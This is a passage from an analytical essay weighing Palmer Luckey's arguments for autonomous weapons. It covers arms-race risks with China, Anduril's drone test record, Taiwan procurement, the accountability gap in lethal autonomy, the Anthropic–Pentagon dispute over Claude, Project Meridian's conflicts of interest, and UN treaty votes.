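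One objection is that American autonomous weapons will speed up an arms race with China. If both countries build swarms, neither may gain an advantage, and both will have less time to think in a crisis. Luckey could answer that an even race is better than a Chinese lead, which is fair if the only alternative is for the United States to stop on its own. A limit that both countries accepted would avoid the problem, but inspectors would struggle to verify it, because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one.

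China also makes far more drones. According to FlightGlobal, CNAS warned that Taiwan has nothing to rival China's massive commercial drone industry. Luckey argues that the United States can't outbuild China in ships, but China may outbuild it in drones too. That should worry him, since he believes mass production decides wars.

The defenders don't need to match China drone for drone, because China has to bring troops and supplies across 100 miles of open water, and the defenders win if they sink enough of the ships. But China can use its own cheap drones to hunt for launchers on Taiwan, so the defenders would need enough weapons to survive that.

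### Anduril's record in tests and in Ukraine

In November 2025, the press reported a series of failures of Anduril systems. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described two crashes that month in US Air Force tests of the Altius, a drone that Anduril had called battle-ready. One of the drones fell 8,000 feet. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), which Keegan summarized for Sherwood News, covered other problems. More than a dozen drone boats running Lattice shut down during a Navy test and became a hazard to other vessels. An Anduril counter-drone system also crashed and started a 22-acre fire.

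The reports from Ukraine matter more for Luckey's argument. Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war, and they struggled against Russian electronic warfare. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misjudged how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Autonomy helps against this kind of jamming only if the drone can navigate without satellites, because a drone that chooses its own targets must still determine its location. The Journal reported that Altius drones had also proved vulnerable to jamming and that Ukraine had stopped using them in combat. But Britain's defense ministry told Reuters that Ukraine's navy had recently received Altius drones and was satisfied with them.

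Anduril replied that frequent failure is part of how it develops weapons. "We do fail … a lot," the company said, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said it runs thousands of tests a year and had fixed an Altius launch fault in two days. It acknowledged that Altius and Ghost struggled in Ukraine at first, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Anduril says the redesigned Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests.

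This is a reasonable defense of failing in tests, but a weaker one of calling a drone battle-ready before it can cope with jamming. Hit rates also affect deterrence directly. 1,000 drones would score 800 hits at an 80% hit rate, but only 100 to 150 at 10 to 15%.

Later tests have gone better. In June 2026 Taiwan's army fired Altius drones at targets at sea for the first time and hit all of them, according to ETtoday's *陸軍天馬操演Altius-600M無人機首度對海打擊 命中率100％* (2026). Cenciotti (2026) reports in *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* that a helicopter crew in a US Army test launched a larger Altius, which found its target autonomously and struck it. These tests resolve some of the doubts about reliability, but they do not show how the drones would perform against Chinese jamming.

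Fury took part in the Air Force's first live-fire test of an uncrewed fighter jet (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the first Fury from the company's new Ohio factory left the production line on July 27, 2026, four months after production began. That is quick for a new fighter, but much slower than building a bomber every 63 minutes.

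### Money and weapons for Taiwan in 2026

The Pentagon has asked for enough money to test Luckey's idea on a large scale. It wants to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, from $225 million in fiscal year 2026 to about $55 billion in 2027, more than 240 times as much. According to The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst said at the May hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 had anticipated.

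Taiwan's own stock is small. Its army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones in 2025. Ukraine sent about a million drones to the front in 2024, according to one of its deputy prime ministers, and made 96% of them itself.

Luckey wants Taiwan to produce more weapons. In *Defense revolution is underway* (2026), a June article for the Taipei Times, he wrote that China had made significant progress in autonomous weapons over the past year. He praised Taiwan's plan to become a drone-making hub by 2030 and said that Anduril had added more than 15 Taiwanese suppliers. At a forum in Taipei on September 19, he urged Taiwan to make weapons for export too, arguing that foreign orders could sustain the industry it needs for long-term deterrence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports* (2026).

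*安杜里爾創辦人倡議台灣建「自由堡壘」 公司擴大對台工業合作* (何, 2026) reports that in the same speech Luckey called freedom Taiwan's most powerful weapon for deterring conflict. The article also describes a recent exercise in which one operator used two Altius systems against several targets at sea, which is still far from one operator for every 100.

The biggest obstacle that month was President Trump's delay in approving a $14 billion package of American arms for Taiwan. Blanchard (2026) reports in *Defence firm Anduril says US delay on Taiwan arms sales affecting its business* that the package had been waiting for his approval for months. After meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Trump said he was holding it back and called it a "very good negotiating chip". Luckey told reporters that the delay was hurting Anduril's business with Taiwan and slowing progress in other areas.

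But Luckey did not demand that Trump approve the sale whatever the consequences. He said Trump was in a difficult position because China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which technology companies need. China can therefore use trade to delay the weapons that are supposed to deter it. The delay may also lead Chinese leaders to doubt that the United States would fight for Taiwan, and better drones would not remove that doubt.

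## Who decides how autonomous weapons are used, and who answers for them

Luckey's third argument is that elected governments, not the companies that build autonomous weapons, should decide how to use them. This leaves open what the person on the battlefield decides, and Luckey and Anduril have described that person's role differently over the years.

### From a "human in the loop" to someone responsible

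In August 2022 Luckey told an audience in Sydney that Anduril would always have a "human in the loop". Scott-Stevenson, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, quoted him as explaining that the software was "not making any life or death decisions without a person who's directly responsible". She thought this was at odds with his statement earlier that evening that autonomy would be critical because armies might one day use billions of robots, too many for people to pilot individually.

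Both statements can be true, because an operator can approve an attack without piloting anything. But at 30 seconds per approval, a billion attacks would take operators more than eight million hours.

At Pepperdine in October 2024, Luckey mocked the idea that a robot should never decide who lives and dies. TechCrunch asked Anduril what he meant, and Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide* reproduces the answer. A spokesperson said Luckey did not mean that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, only that he was worried about "bad people using bad AI".

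Trae Stephens, another Anduril co-founder, had earlier spoken of an "accountable, responsible party in the loop" for every decision that could be lethal. The spokesperson also said Stephens had meant only that someone is accountable, not that a human should always make the decision.

This changes what "in the loop" means. As Anduril uses the term, a commander who launches a swarm and then loses contact with it could still be in the loop, as long as they answer for the result.

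If Luckey already meant this in 2022, his later statements are consistent with his promise. The kill switch he described in May 2025 puts a person on the loop instead of in it. Thubron reported that Luckey defended using AI in "life-and-death decision-making" on *Fox News Sunday* in December 2025. Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey* quotes him rejecting the rule that "you should never allow a robot to pull the trigger". But most people who heard the 2022 promise would have thought Anduril accepted that rule.

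Luckey has consistently said that a person must be responsible, but he no longer suggests that a person must approve each attack. His current position is close to the Pentagon's, since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require approval of each attack either. It is harder to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Luckey did not want robots to kill on their own. Six months after that statement, he told the TED audience about machines that would have to fight without a radio link.

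### The responsibility gap

Luckey's test for a weapon includes the question "Are people taking responsibility for this use of force?" The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that nobody can be when an autonomous weapon kills people it should not have killed. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict or control what it does. The commander ordered the launch but did not choose the target. The machine did, but punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is therefore wrong. He compares them to child soldiers,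 who are independent enough to act unpredictably but too immature to bear the blame.

The usual reply is that the commander remains responsible, as with any other weapon. How well this works depends on what went wrong. Imagine that a drone sent to hunt tanks destroys an ambulance:

- The commander knew that ambulances used the road and launched anyway. The commander is to blame, just as if the weapon had been artillery.
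- The manufacturer sent out a faulty software update, and the army installed it without testing it again. The people who released and accepted the update are to blame.
- The tests were honest, the commander was careful, and the drone made one of the rare mistakes that everyone knew to expect.

Only the last case leaves a gap in responsibility. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) addresses it by comparing weapons to engineered products such as bridges, which also fail at some low rate. Officials decide what failure rate is acceptable and can be blamed for setting it too high. If the rate is reasonable, the death is a terrible accident, much like one caused by a shell that a gust of wind blows off course.

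This is a good answer for a weapon whose error rate is known, but a weaker one when nobody has measured that rate in the conditions where the weapon will be used, because officials then have no reliable number to approve. Sparrow was also writing about machines much more independent than today's loitering munitions, so his argument may become more relevant as the software improves.

A person can be morally responsible and still face no legal consequences. Military commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their soldiers' crimes, but a drone cannot commit a crime, so that rule is hard to apply. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless might not be convicted.

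Manufacturers have legal protection too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The White House's June 2026 memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties when they use AI, but that would not help the people in the ambulance in a war abroad.

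Luckey's question is a reasonable start, but it is too easy to answer yes, because a general can publicly take responsibility and keep the same job. To answer Sparrow, the test would have to require that a particular person knew how the weapon could fail, could limit where and when it attacked, and would be punished for using it recklessly. Luckey could accept this stricter test without contradicting his case.

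### Should a company be able to refuse?

In March 2026 Luckey told the New York Post that decisions about military AI must stay "in the hands of the people". He said that anyone who wants a defense company to go beyond what the law and elected leaders require is rejecting democracy in favor of a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He argues that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so if executives choose which lawful military uses to allow, unelected people control part of the country's foreign policy.

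He was commenting on a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request," he said. Amodei argued that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, although he did not rule them out forever.

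The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a designation it usually reserves for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI reached their own agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued on March 9, and employees of Google and OpenAI supported the lawsuit. On March 26 a US judge blocked the label and a ban on government use of Claude, according to headlines in Fortune, but this early ruling did not end the case.

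In June the White House moved further toward Luckey's position. In a memorandum, it told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its AI policy, according to Small Wars Journal. Officials can waive this requirement for up to a year.

Luckey is right that a company would be making its own foreign policy if it sold weapons to a country that the government had forbidden it to supply. But declining a sale is different, because the law permits companies to sell many things to the Pentagon without requiring them to. When the government needs a product, the Defense Production Act lets the president order a company to prioritize government contracts. Congress would have had little reason to pass that law if companies already had a democratic duty to accept every lawful order.

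The power of a company's refusal depends on whether the government can buy the product elsewhere. Luckey's other example is Google, which withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. He said that letting such protests succeed would have given Silicon Valley executives "more foreign policy power than the president". But Maven continued with other contractors. Anthropic's refusal mattered more because it had been the only supplier of its kind before the OpenAI and xAI deals. Even so, the Pentagon found alternatives within weeks.

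SpaceX is a better example for Luckey. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend the company's Starlink satellite service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use it for an attack on Russia's fleet. Ukraine had no comparable service, and the refusal directly affected a military operation. A company that runs a network or updates its weapons' software every night keeps a kind of control that a maker of artillery shells loses on delivery. This makes Luckey's promise to follow the government's decisions valuable to Anduril's customers.

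Even so, Luckey makes some of these choices himself. No law required Anduril to keep facial recognition out of its systems. Luckey did so because he considered it too unreliable, which is similar to Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. Luckey could answer that Anduril only decided not to build a feature, whereas Anthropic tried to restrict how the Pentagon used a product it had already bought. That difference is real, but it supports a narrower complaint than the charge of replacing democracy.

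Luckey also accepts some public control over his own industry. When President Trump threatened in January 2026 to restrict defense companies' stock buybacks and dividends, Luckey supported the idea. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that "when you are on the dole", the public should be able to impose whatever restrictions it wants. This put him at odds with much of the industry, though Anduril, then a private company, had no buybacks or dividends to restrict.

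### Companies also influence policy by giving advice

The worry that unelected executives shape foreign policy applies both when they refuse a contract and when they persuade officials to buy more weapons and loosen the rules.

Joe Lonsdale, an Anduril investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, told TechCrunch in 2024 that defense companies "don't make the policy, and don't want to make the policy". But he had also said that the industry should "teach the Navy, teach the DoD, teach Congress" about AI. Anduril and Palantir had together spent over $4 million on lobbying by October of that year, according to Slashdot. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blaming excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China.

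This is not undemocratic in itself, since officials can ignore advice and need to hear from people who understand the technology. Luckey's public speeches are easy to defend because anyone can hear and answer them. Advice is a bigger problem when it is given in private, mostly by people who would profit from it, to officials who have no other expert opinion to compare it with.

### Project Meridian

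On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Luckey, Musk and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian. The project is meant to identify the weapons and technologies that American troops will need in future wars, and to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. Its findings are due by January 28, 2027, in a public report with a classified annex, according to Stanciuc's *Project Meridian* (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, will commission the work through a partner organization that Hegseth's memo does not name.

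The conflict of interest is plain, because SpaceX launches national-security satellites and Anduril supplies the Pentagon with jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and uncrewed jets. Michael said in December 2025 that he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). NPR reported in October that the appointments had raised ethics concerns.

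This matters even if Luckey is acting in good faith. Days before the announcement, an interviewer asked him how the United States could regain its dominance on the battlefield. He said it needed unified command and control, with every sensor able to serve every weapon, Terrill reported. That may be good advice, and many officers would agree with it, but it also describes Lattice, which Anduril sells.

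Hegseth said that Meridian was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" and that it would identify "the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master". This limits its role on paper, but a list of capabilities that the military must master could easily influence what it buys. In the same speech, Hegseth announced a new buyer within the Pentagon, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to be established by October 1, 2027, with its own budget and purchasing authority.

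In the sharply critical article *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) says the command's purchasing powers are designed to prevent effective oversight. Turse also reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. That would fit badly with Luckey's claim that AI makes weapons more precise, because people near those battlefields could be harmed if the weapons proved imprecise.

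Three watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight, have sued over Meridian. They say the Pentagon failed to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act (CREW, *New lawsuit challenges Hegseth’s illegal "Future of Warfare" committee*). That 1972 law requires advisory committees to represent a fair balance of viewpoints, announce their meetings and generally open their records to the public. The groups object that Meridian lacks transparency and balance (Terrill, 2026, *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance*).

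The unnamed partner organization could matter in court. In 1990, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover an expert panel that a private contractor had set up for the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon might argue that Meridian is similar, although Hegseth announced the project and its leaders himself.

Whatever the court decides, the law's requirements are close to what follows from Luckey's own principle. If decisions about weapons belong to the people, the people need to know who is advising their government and what the advice is. A public report in January would help, as would adding experts who don't sell weapons and having Luckey step aside from recommendations that affect Anduril's products.

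### Is there a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations?

At Pepperdine, Luckey also said America's adversaries were running a "shadow campaign" at the UN to keep Western countries from using AI in weapons. If he is right, foreign governments are manipulating the democratic debate he wants to protect.

A government could support a ban on autonomous weapons in public and ignore it in private. The Soviet Union did something similar with earlier weapons. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. Soviet agents also encouraged Western protests against the neutron bomb in the late 1970s.

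But that strategy would normally involve supporting the ban, and Russia has opposed it. The UN General Assembly has passed three resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons. They asked for reports and consultations and encouraged countries to move toward an agreement, but didn't ban anything.

| Vote | For | Against | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | For | Against |
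| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | Against | Against |

China abstained in 2023, and its position gives Luckey's suspicion more support than Russia's does. In 2018 China said it favored banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It has since defined a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other things, it is impossible to switch off, so a drone with a kill switch would not count. China could therefore appear to support a ban while giving up very little.

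Still, neither country leads the push for a treaty. The public record shows that mostly small and medium-sized countries lead it, and that Russia has repeatedly opposed it. Austria has sponsored the resolutions, many Latin American countries support binding rules, and the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups have argued for them for years. Adversaries may be secretly trying to influence these groups, and votes alone can't rule that out, but Luckey would need evidence of it.

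The more detailed talks take place in Geneva, where a group of government experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 countries said the group's draft was ready to be a basis for negotiations. But the group works by consensus, so any member, including Russia and the United States, can block a result. There was still no treaty when the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross renewed their appeal in August 2026.

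After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to China's account, the United States and China should keep AI "always under human control".

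Even a written promise to keep humans "involved" would leave most of the disagreement unresolved, because it could mean that a person must approve every attack or only that a commander must decide to launch the weapon. Luckey could accept the looser requirement without changing his position.
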